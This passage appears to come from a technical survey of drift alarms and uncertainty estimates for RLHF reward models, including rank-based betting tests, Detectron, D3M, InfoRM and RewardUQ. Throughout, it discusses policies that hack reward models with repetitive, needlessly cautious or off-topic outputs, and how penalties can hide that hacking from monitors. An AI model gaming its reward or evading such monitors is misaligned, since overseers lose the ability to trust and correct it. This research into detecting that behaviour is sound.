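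Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the mean rises only to 0.21, about 16 percent of windows exceed the threshold, so the alarm takes an average of about six windows, or 2,500 inputs, to go off. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the average time to a correct alarm as a second goal, alongside controlling false alarms.

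The calculation fails if the inputs are not independent. Suppose the 400 inputs come from 40 conversations, with ten inputs each, and disagreements in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect described earlier gives an effective sample size of 73. The true standard error is therefore 0.012, and about one window in ten causes a false alarm.

### Testing again and again

Even with independent inputs, about one window in 740 exceeds the threshold by chance, so a developer who checks a window every hour would get a false alarm about once a month.

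Sampling error in the reference set makes this worse. If the reference set also holds only 400 inputs, its mean has a standard error of 0.005 too. If that mean came out at 0.195 by chance, the threshold would be 0.210, only two standard errors above the true mean, and one window in 44 would cause a false alarm. The threshold would stay too low for every later window, because they all use the same reference set.

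Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve both problems by looking only at ranks. The $n$ reference scores divide the scale into $n+1$ slots, and each new score falls into one of them. If nothing has changed, the probability that new score number $t$ falls into slot $j$ is

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new scores in that slot. With three reference scores, the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of the four slots. If it falls into the top one, the next has a probability of 2/5 of doing the same and 1/5 for each other slot, because the first result suggests that the top slot is wide. The formula therefore allows for an unlucky reference set.

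The test then bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each input:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}(1+\lambda_tZ_t).$$

$Z_t$ measures how far the new rank lies above or below its expected value, and the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier inputs. Without drift, $Z_t$ averages zero, so no way of choosing the stakes can raise the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, however long monitoring continues. With drift, the ranks tend to fall on one side of their expected value, the stakes adapt, and the wealth grows.

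A small reference set still limits what any such test can detect. Kuang and Xia prove that if the scores are Gaussian and their mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, a test that controls false alarms for every possible distribution detects the shift with a probability of at most

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt n\,|\mu|-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution and $\alpha$ the permitted chance of a false alarm. A rise from 0.20 to 0.215 in the earlier example is a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 reference inputs and $\alpha=0.05$, the chance of ever detecting it is at most 44 percent. With 1,000, the limit is 99.9 percent.

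An alarm based on mean disagreement also misses changes that cancel out. If half the inputs become more familiar and half less so, the mean can stay at 0.20. In simulations of such symmetric changes, the basic rank test detected almost none within 1,000 inputs, while a version that bets on the distance from the middle rank detected nearly all of them. Developers can run both tests by splitting the initial wealth between them.

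The method needs only one number per input, so a single network can provide it. Kuang and Xia used the entropy of one image classifier's predictions to detect heavily corrupted photographs. With a reference set of 50 clean images, the test reached an 80 percent detection rate after 20 corrupted images. An older test that adds each new input to the reference set needed 40 because the corrupted images it added soon made later ones look normal.

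### Harmless drift

A statistically sound alarm can still flag a harmless change. If users start to write longer prompts, the ensemble's members may disagree more even though the reward model ranks responses as well as before. Developers who investigate many such alarms will learn to ignore them.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They use labeled data to find a cutoff on the predicted error that separates large errors from small ones, then track how many new inputs exceed it. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank most inputs correctly. In experiments with tabular data, the predictions explained less than 30 percent of the variance in the errors.

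On thousands of artificial shifts, this test detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and later years, it detected only 48 percent of the harmful shifts, but 2 percent of its alarms were false. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs with small errors do not exceed the cutoff more often after the shift. Checking this assumption requires labels.

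An error predictor for a reward model would need human preferences that the reward model has not trained on, and it might still miss a new kind of exploit. Disagreement does not need these labels, but Amoukou and colleagues point out that it relies on correlations that do not always hold. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), which tracks a model's risk with a betting test, also warns that unpredictable shifts limit any assurance of safety.

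### Training models to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test that deliberately creates the disagreement that arises by accident in an ordinary ensemble. Detectron trains new classifiers to fit a deployed classifier's training data while contradicting that classifier on the new inputs. These goals conflict if the new inputs resemble the training data, but are easy to meet together if the training data doesn't determine how to classify the new inputs.

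The training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{training data}}\ell\;+\;\frac{1}{|Q|+1}\sum_{\text{new inputs}}\tilde\ell ,$$

up to a constant factor. Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $|Q|$ is the number of new inputs, and $\tilde\ell$ is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability over the answers that the deployed one did not choose. The small weight is meant to make contradicting every new input worth less than getting one more training example right. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the inputs that no earlier one has contradicted, and records the share of inputs that at least one contradicts. It repeats the procedure 100 times on familiar held-out inputs. If the share for the new inputs is higher than in 95 percent of those runs, it raises an alarm. A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead.

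*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopts Detectron because it needs little tuning and works best with fewer than 100 inputs. But developers must keep the training data available and train new classifiers for every window.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, D3M, that avoids this with a single network. The network's last layer outputs a Gaussian distribution over the logits for each input. D3M draws many sets of predictions for a window of inputs, measures how often each set differs from the network's average prediction, and keeps the highest rate. It does the same in advance for many windows of familiar data, and raises an alarm when a new window's rate is unusually high compared with theirs. Monitoring takes one forward pass per input and no training.

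The table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs. All three shifts make the deployed classifier less accurate. The photographs are newly collected and show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, and the tissue slides and heart records come from hospitals outside the training data. D3M allows false alarms in 10 percent of unchanged windows, and the other methods allow them in 5 percent.

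| Method | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, differing labels | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Distance between features | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
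| D3M | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 | 38 / 25 / 69 |

Deliberate disagreement helps most when there are few inputs. On the tissue slides, Detectron detected nearly every shift with ten images. With 50 images, the ordinary ensemble's differing labels revealed only 13 percent of shifts, while the entropy of its predictions revealed 82 percent. A student that has learned only the ensemble's average could supply that entropy, so losing the disagreement may matter less for a drift alarm than for a reward penalty.

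D3M came close to Detectron with far less computation, though the comparison favors D3M because it had a looser limit on false alarms. Its results were also erratic. On the heart records, detection fell from 38 to 25 percent when the number of patients doubled, and the standard deviation between runs reached 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that models that differ only in the last layer make predictions that are too similar, so they have to raise the sampling temperature to get more disagreement. If the temperature is too high, D3M flags everything.

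D3M ignored some harmless drift. A model trained on pre-2018 records to predict deaths in hospital remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

Both papers tested only classifiers. A reward model's choice between two responses is also a classification, so developers could apply either test to pairs of responses. During RLHF, however, Detectron would require fine-tuning several reward models at every check.

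### Distance from the starting model's responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures drift without any disagreement. Its reward model, InfoRM, first compresses the backbone's features into a short code of 128 or 256 numbers. For each response, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, draws a code $z$ from it and computes the reward from that. The loss on a preference pair is

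$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(z^+)-r(z^-)\big)+\beta_{\mathrm{IB}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,\mathcal N)+\mathrm{KL}(p^-\,\|\,\mathcal N)\big],$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the two responses' code distributions and $\mathcal N$ is a standard Gaussian. A code that carries no information about its response costs nothing in the second term. The network therefore has a reason to keep only what helps predict preferences, an approach known as an information bottleneck.

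The researchers then collect codes for the starting model's responses and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new code,

$$d^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the starting model's responses hardly vary. If the codes are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers it averages 128, and only 1 percent of the starting model's responses exceed about 168. InfoRM flags responses beyond that point as outliers, and the share of flagged responses measures how far the policy has drifted. In a window of 400, one would expect 4 flags without drift.

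The 1 percent rate is only nominal, because the researchers drop extreme responses from the reference set to make it look more Gaussian. Dropping them shrinks $\Sigma$, which makes ordinary responses more likely to exceed the cutoff.

A test of whether the flag tracks reward hacking used GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 data sets, hacked responses consistently lay much farther from the starting model's responses than normal ones did. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave a better policy than a KL penalty did.

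This evidence is encouraging but consists mostly of plots, so it is hard to tell how many hacked responses the flag misses. GPT-4's three criteria also describe responses that look odd, so a confident false statement in an ordinary style fits none of them, and it might not be an outlier either. The flag depends on the compressed code, since outliers among an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacking.

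The paper's penalty subtracts a multiple of the distance $d$ from the reward. GPT-4 compared responses from Llama 2 policies trained using InfoRM with and without this penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it preferred the responses from the policy trained with the penalty in 39.2 percent of comparisons and those from the policy trained without it in 16.3 percent. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already prevented most reward hacking, the figures were 28.2 and 24.2 percent.

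The paper argues that the penalty is equivalent to pessimism about the reward. Its proof assumes that the preference data comes from the starting model and that the reward is linear in the code. The proof also treats one worst case for the whole policy as equal to a separate worst case for each response, but the earlier AdvPO example shows that the two can differ.

### Retraining the reward model after drift

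Once developers find drift, they can stop training, collect new labels or make better use of the labels they have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) take the last approach in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that cannot fit human preferences everywhere will fit them best on the responses that dominate its training data, which come from the starting model. Even unlimited data from the starting model would not make the reward model as accurate as it could be on the current policy's responses.

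They retrain the reward model on the same preference pairs, but weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} .$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. Training then continues against the new reward model, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy instead of the original one.

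The weights can vary enormously, so a few pairs can dominate the loss. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 5 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 131 times as likely. If 999 pairs have weight 1 and one has weight 1,000, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over four pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which removes most of the correction. A weight of a million becomes 1.014, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps about 90 percent of its weight. A second adjustment limits large weights further.

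The method nevertheless worked well for summarization. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, a gold model scored 62.9 percent of the summaries above the reference summaries after standard PPO, 71.4 percent after two rounds of the new method and 73.6 percent after three. With 6.9 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 percent. The gains on chatbot prompts were only 3 to 4 points.

Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a separate comparison with one seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent. Adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6 percent after two rounds and 71.7 after three.

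Reweighting cannot add information about responses that nobody has compared. If the policy has found a new exploit, the data may contain no similar pair, in which case developers need new labels. The method also requires the starting model's probability for every response in the data. It does not apply directly after deployment, because developers do not know how probable users' new prompts were before and after the change.

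### Choosing a signal for the alarm

A compressed ensemble's disagreement estimates don't need to be as accurate for an alarm as for a reward penalty, because developers use the same estimates to set the alarm's threshold. If a distilled student's estimates are half the original ensemble's on every input, the reference mean in the first example falls to 0.10 and the threshold to 0.1075, and the same windows set off the alarm. The alarm fails if the student underestimates disagreement only on unfamiliar inputs, which can happen when its transfer set contains only familiar ones.

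A student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction can supply the entropy of that prediction, but entropy also rises when familiar inputs become more ambiguous. It can also fall on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the translation student that was more certain about unfamiliar French text than about familiar English text. A second threshold, set below the reference mean, would catch that case.

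Last-layer formulas, D3M and models with several heads on one backbone all miss drifted inputs whose features look familiar. Even a perfect copy of the ensemble misses errors that all its members make. A merged reward model outputs only a score. Developers can monitor the distribution of these scores after deployment, but during RLHF the scores rise whether the policy is improving or hacking the reward.

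A signal also becomes less reliable for detecting drift once it is part of the reward. Policies trained with InfoRM's distance penalty produced few outliers, but the penalty would have reduced outliers even if the policies had found another way to hack the reward. Developers who penalize a student's variance should therefore monitor drift with a signal the policy has not been trained against, such as the distance from the starting model's responses or the original ensemble's outputs on a small sample.

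## Comparing compressed uncertainty with a full ensemble

Developers who replace an ensemble with a compressed model usually check the compressed model's accuracy and calibration error. Both can stay the same or improve even when the model has lost all the information in the disagreement among the ensemble's members.

### Good scores without useful uncertainty

A reward model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence is the same on every input. Developers compute this error by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model picks the response people prefer in 70 percent of pairs, changing its confidence to 70 percent on every pair puts all its predictions in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy. Its choices and accuracy stay the same. *JUCAL* (2026) calls such a change "absurd" because it discards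 all the model's information about individual inputs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that score steps of reasoning, likewise warns that binned measures can favor a model that gives every input the same average score.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains that calibration averages over all the inputs a model cannot tell apart, so errors on them can cancel. For example, if people always prefer the first response in one kind of pair and always the second in another, equally common kind, a model that gives the first response a 0.5 probability of being preferred in every pair is perfectly calibrated. Its uncertainty is still entirely epistemic, because more training could have taught it the right answer to every pair.

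Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter test that looks at the spread as well. It groups inputs on which the members make the same set of predictions, and requires the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency $f$ to equal their variance. But if $\bar p$ is their average prediction,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(f-p_m)^2=(f-\bar p)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2,$$

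so the condition holds whenever $f=\bar p$, whatever the variance. A student that outputs only a calibrated average therefore passes.

A student can even pass a calibration test that its teacher ensemble fails. For example, an ensemble's average prediction might be 0.7 on two equally large groups of response pairs. Its members agree on the first group, where people prefer the first response 80 percent of the time, and disagree on the second, where people prefer it 60 percent of the time. The ensemble fails in both groups because 0.7 matches neither frequency. A student trained only on the average cannot tell the groups apart, and it passes because the frequency across the two groups combined is exactly 70 percent.

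Testing only on familiar inputs also hides the loss in the quality of uncertainty estimates. In experiments on small photographs, *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) found that a student model trained on the ensemble's average prediction gave decent uncertainty estimates on familiar images but significantly worse estimates than the ensemble on unfamiliar ones.

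### What a penalty and an alarm need

If a student halves every spread, a drift alarm still works as before once recalibrated, but a reward penalty doesn't, because it requires spreads of the right size and order on the policy's own responses. In the example below, response A has an average score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, response B has an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and both penalties have a coefficient of 1.

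| Reward | Spread | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | Full | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.80 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Halved | 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.40 | 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.20 |
| Mean minus variance | Full | 2.0 − 1.44 = 0.56 | 1.4 − 0.16 = 1.24 |
| Mean minus variance | Halved | 2.0 − 0.36 = 1.64 | 1.4 − 0.04 = 1.36 |

Halving the standard deviations halves the first penalty and quarters the second. With either penalty, the policy now favors A instead of B. Doubling the first coefficient or quadrupling the second would restore the preference for B, but only if the student understates every spread by the same factor.

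Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Five prediction heads share one network, and a policy trained in the simulator loses reward where the heads disagree. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's actual errors, but only 4.6 percent of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a Gaussian spread of the right size. The factor by which the spread must be multiplied to reach 68 percent grew with the number of steps, from 6.6 for a single step to 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368.

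Sharing a network probably explains part of why the compressed ensemble's spread is too narrow. In models that Singh trained, the squared error one step ahead was 7.6 times what the spread implied for five heads on a shared network, and 2.6 times for five separate networks. However, the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the comparison used only four stretches of robot data. Even the full ensemble's spread was too narrow, presumably because its members shared some errors. Singh didn't train a policy, so the effect of the wrongly scaled uncertainty is unknown.

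### Measuring what is left

Several measures are in common use, and most of them do not change when every spread halves.

| Measure | What it compares | If every spread halves |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | The averaged prediction's confidence with its accuracy | No change |
| Calibration error of bounds | Upper and lower bounds on a probability with the observed frequency | Tends to rise |
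| Rank correlation with the teacher | The order in which student and ensemble rank responses by disagreement | No change |
| AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs with uncertainty on familiar ones | No change |
| Share of confident errors | Wrong choices made with separate score intervals with all choices | Stays the same or rises |

The second and last measures need an interval for each score. *RewardUQ* forms it by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the score and subtracting the same amount, and calls a choice confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With scores of 1.0 and 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.3 each and a multiple of 2, the intervals run from 0.4 to 1.6 and from −0.4 to 0.8, so they overlap and the choice is not confident. Within these intervals, the gap between the scores ranges from −0.4 to 2.0, which puts the probability that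 people prefer the first response between 40 and 88 percent. If the standard deviations halve, that range narrows to 55–80 percent, and the choice becomes confident because the intervals no longer overlap.

The calibration error of bounds counts only violations, such as an upper bound below the observed frequency. A model that always gives bounds of 0 and 100 percent gets a perfect score, so this measure is useful only alongside another that favors narrow intervals.

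*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) says that rank correlations between uncertainty and prediction error are popular because different methods express uncertainty on different scales. It also says that a very inaccurate model can have a high correlation even if its uncertainty estimates are of little practical value. Correlating a student's uncertainty with the ensemble's disagreement avoids that problem, but pooling responses to different prompts causes another. Suppose 81 percent of the variance in the ensemble's disagreement lies between prompts, and the student has learned only each prompt's average. The Pearson correlation between the student's estimates and the ensemble's disagreement is then 0.9. Yet the student deducts the same amount from every response to a prompt, so its penalty has no effect in best-of-n or GRPO. Developers should compute the correlation within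 each prompt, and also compare the sizes of the student's and the ensemble's spreads there.

These tests have to use the kind of inputs the model will receive in use. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* concludes that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behavior on changed data. It rates the last-layer Laplace approximation medium for calibration but low for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and rates separately trained ensembles high for both. These ratings roughly summarize image experiments with different designs. The survey also recommends comparing methods at equal compute, because an ensemble's advantage comes partly from extra training.

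### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. It tested four:

- twenty small neural networks as heads on a fixed backbone
- eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head
- dropout before the final layer of a policy trained with DPO, with twenty random masks
- a Bayesian linear head on a fixed backbone

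The starting models were Qwen3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models that their developers had already tuned for reward modeling on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained on three preference data sets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback and tested the results on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

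To rank the methods, they combined accuracy and confidence in one score. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong choices, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them, the score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_{0.2}=\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

Confident correct choices raise the score and confident errors lower it. The constant 0.2 is a compromise. With 0, the score would not reflect the model's overall accuracy, and with 1 it would depend heavily on that accuracy.

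The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the small neural heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two fixed-backbone methods did much better with a Skywork model than with a general Qwen3 model, and with Qwen3 they scored below adapters and dropout. This is expected, because a fixed backbone's features have to be useful for judging responses before the head is trained. Some of the benefit may come from the amount of data, since the Skywork models had learned from about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains.

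The four methods differed little in calibration. On the two models the paper examines most closely, all four had calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01. The one clear failure was on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error of the neural heads rose sharply.

A high ranking score does not mean that a method's spread would make a good penalty. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and is confident on 400 of those and on 40 of its 200 errors, for a score of 0.37. If halving its spreads made it confident on 600 correct choices and 80 errors, the score would rise to 0.49, although the number of confident errors had doubled. With no spread, every choice would be confident and the score would be 0.40, which is also better than the original. The paper's calibration limits, 0.05 for predictions and 0.01 for bounds, would not rule out a model with no spread.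 Its bound error would be half its ordinary calibration error, so it would pass both limits if the ordinary error were below 0.02.

The comparison also leaves out an ensemble of fully separate reward models, so it does not show how much any of the four methods loses by sharing a backbone. The researchers skipped RLHF to study the estimates without the complications of policy training. This is reasonable, but it means that all the test responses came from a fixed benchmark and none from a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model.

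### Why larger models disagree less

*RewardUQ* found that accuracy improved or leveled off as models got larger, while the ranking score improved by smaller and smaller amounts. The paper attributes these shrinking gains to overconfidence in the larger models.

Part of the reason may be what Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls "epistemic uncertainty collapse". For example, the scores that 160 reward models give a response might vary independently with a variance of 1. If the models are divided into ten groups of 16 and each group's average becomes one member of a new ensemble, the variance between the ten members is only about 1/16. Most of the original disagreement remains within the groups, so comparing their averages does not reveal it. Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network resembles such a group because its layers average over many internal units. Several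 large networks would then agree closely, even on inputs for which each contains a variety of possible answers.

Contrary to a common expectation, epistemic uncertainty mostly fell as networks grew in Kirsch's experiments. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, argue that it should increase with size because more parameters give a model more ways to fit the same data. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and showed them pictures of clothing. In the narrowest networks, average mutual information was 0.188 nats higher on clothing than on digits. In networks about 130 times as wide, the difference was 0.100 nats, yet the AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose from 82.4 to 84.8 percent. A recalibrated alarm would therefore have worked slightly better with the wide networks, but a penalty tuned on the narrow networks would have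 been much too weak for the wide ones.

When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, detection of unfamiliar photographs got worse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar failure in ensembles of graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected items. The ensemble members kept agreeing when the inputs changed and errors grew.

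Some of the disagreement lost in compression may be recoverable. Kirsch learned ten masks for a single wide digit classifier, each keeping a different part of its weights. The resulting subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained full-width networks. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, and results with larger image models were mixed.

It is uncertain whether collapse explains *RewardUQ*'s result. Larger reward models also predicted preference probabilities further from 50 percent, so the gaps between their scores were larger. A larger gap can separate two intervals even if the spread stays the same. The paper does not report how the spread changed with model size.

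For language models, the evidence is newer and less discouraging. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much better several models' combined next-token predictions are than those of the average member. This improvement equals the members' disagreement, under a particular measure. In public model families, it shrank in proportion to $N^{-0.12}$ to $N^{-0.20}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size removed 24 to 37 percent of it. The same increase removed an estimated 42 to 53 percent of the avoidable error that remained after combining the models, which disagreement cannot reveal. Disagreement therefore shrinks in larger models but accounts for a growing share of their avoidable error, though the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable.

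The same study measured how much disagreement an ensemble loses when its members share their early training. In small models that predict text one byte at a time, members that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63 percent less than fully independent ones. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained on a late checkpoint had only a quarter to a half of the disagreement of fully trained models that branched off at the same point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a training penalty that pushes members apart. It increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual members worse, which casts some doubt on methods that reward diversity for its own sake.

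These figures are for next-token prediction, and nobody has measured the same curves for reward scores. They still matter for choosing which ensemble to compare a student against. Most reward ensembles start from one pretrained model, so a student can match such an ensemble perfectly and still predict far less disagreement than separately pretrained models would show.

### Costs, surviving uncertainty and tests in RLHF

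The table compares the methods with an ensemble of five reward models. Memory is in multiples of what one reward model uses, and a pass is one run through the backbone. "None found" means we found no published test of that kind of reward model in RLHF.

| Method | Memory | Passes per response | Uncertainty that survives | Tested during RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | 5 | 5 | All of the members' disagreement | Yes (Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues) |
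| Student of the average | 1 | 1 | None for a score; only total uncertainty for a probability | None found |
| Student of the spread | 1 | 1 | An approximation, often poor on inputs unlike the transfer set | None found |
| Student with one head per member | 1 plus heads | 1 plus heads | A separate output for each member, often with too little disagreement | None found |
| Six small models beside a large one | About 1.75 | 1 large, 6 small | Disagreement among the small models and their distance from the large one | None found |
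| Several heads on one backbone | Just over 1 | 1 | Disagreement about how much each shared feature counts | Yes (Ahmed and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues) |
| LoRA adapters in every layer | Just over 1 | 5 | Differences that arise in fine-tuning | Yes (Zhai and colleagues) |
| Dropout before the last layer | 1, or 2 with a DPO reference model | 1, or 2 with a DPO reference model | Sensitivity to missing features | None found as a reward penalty |
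| Averaged weights | 1 | 1 | None | Yes (Ramé and colleagues, Fu and Xue) |
| Last-layer formulas | 1 plus a small matrix | 1 | Distance from the training data in the backbone's features | Yes (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, Ono and colleagues) |
| Predicted variance | 1 | 1 | Mainly noise in human ratings | Yes (Lou and colleagues) |
| Calibrated reward intervals | 1 | 1 | Intervals with guaranteed coverage only on familiar kinds of response | Yes (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*) |
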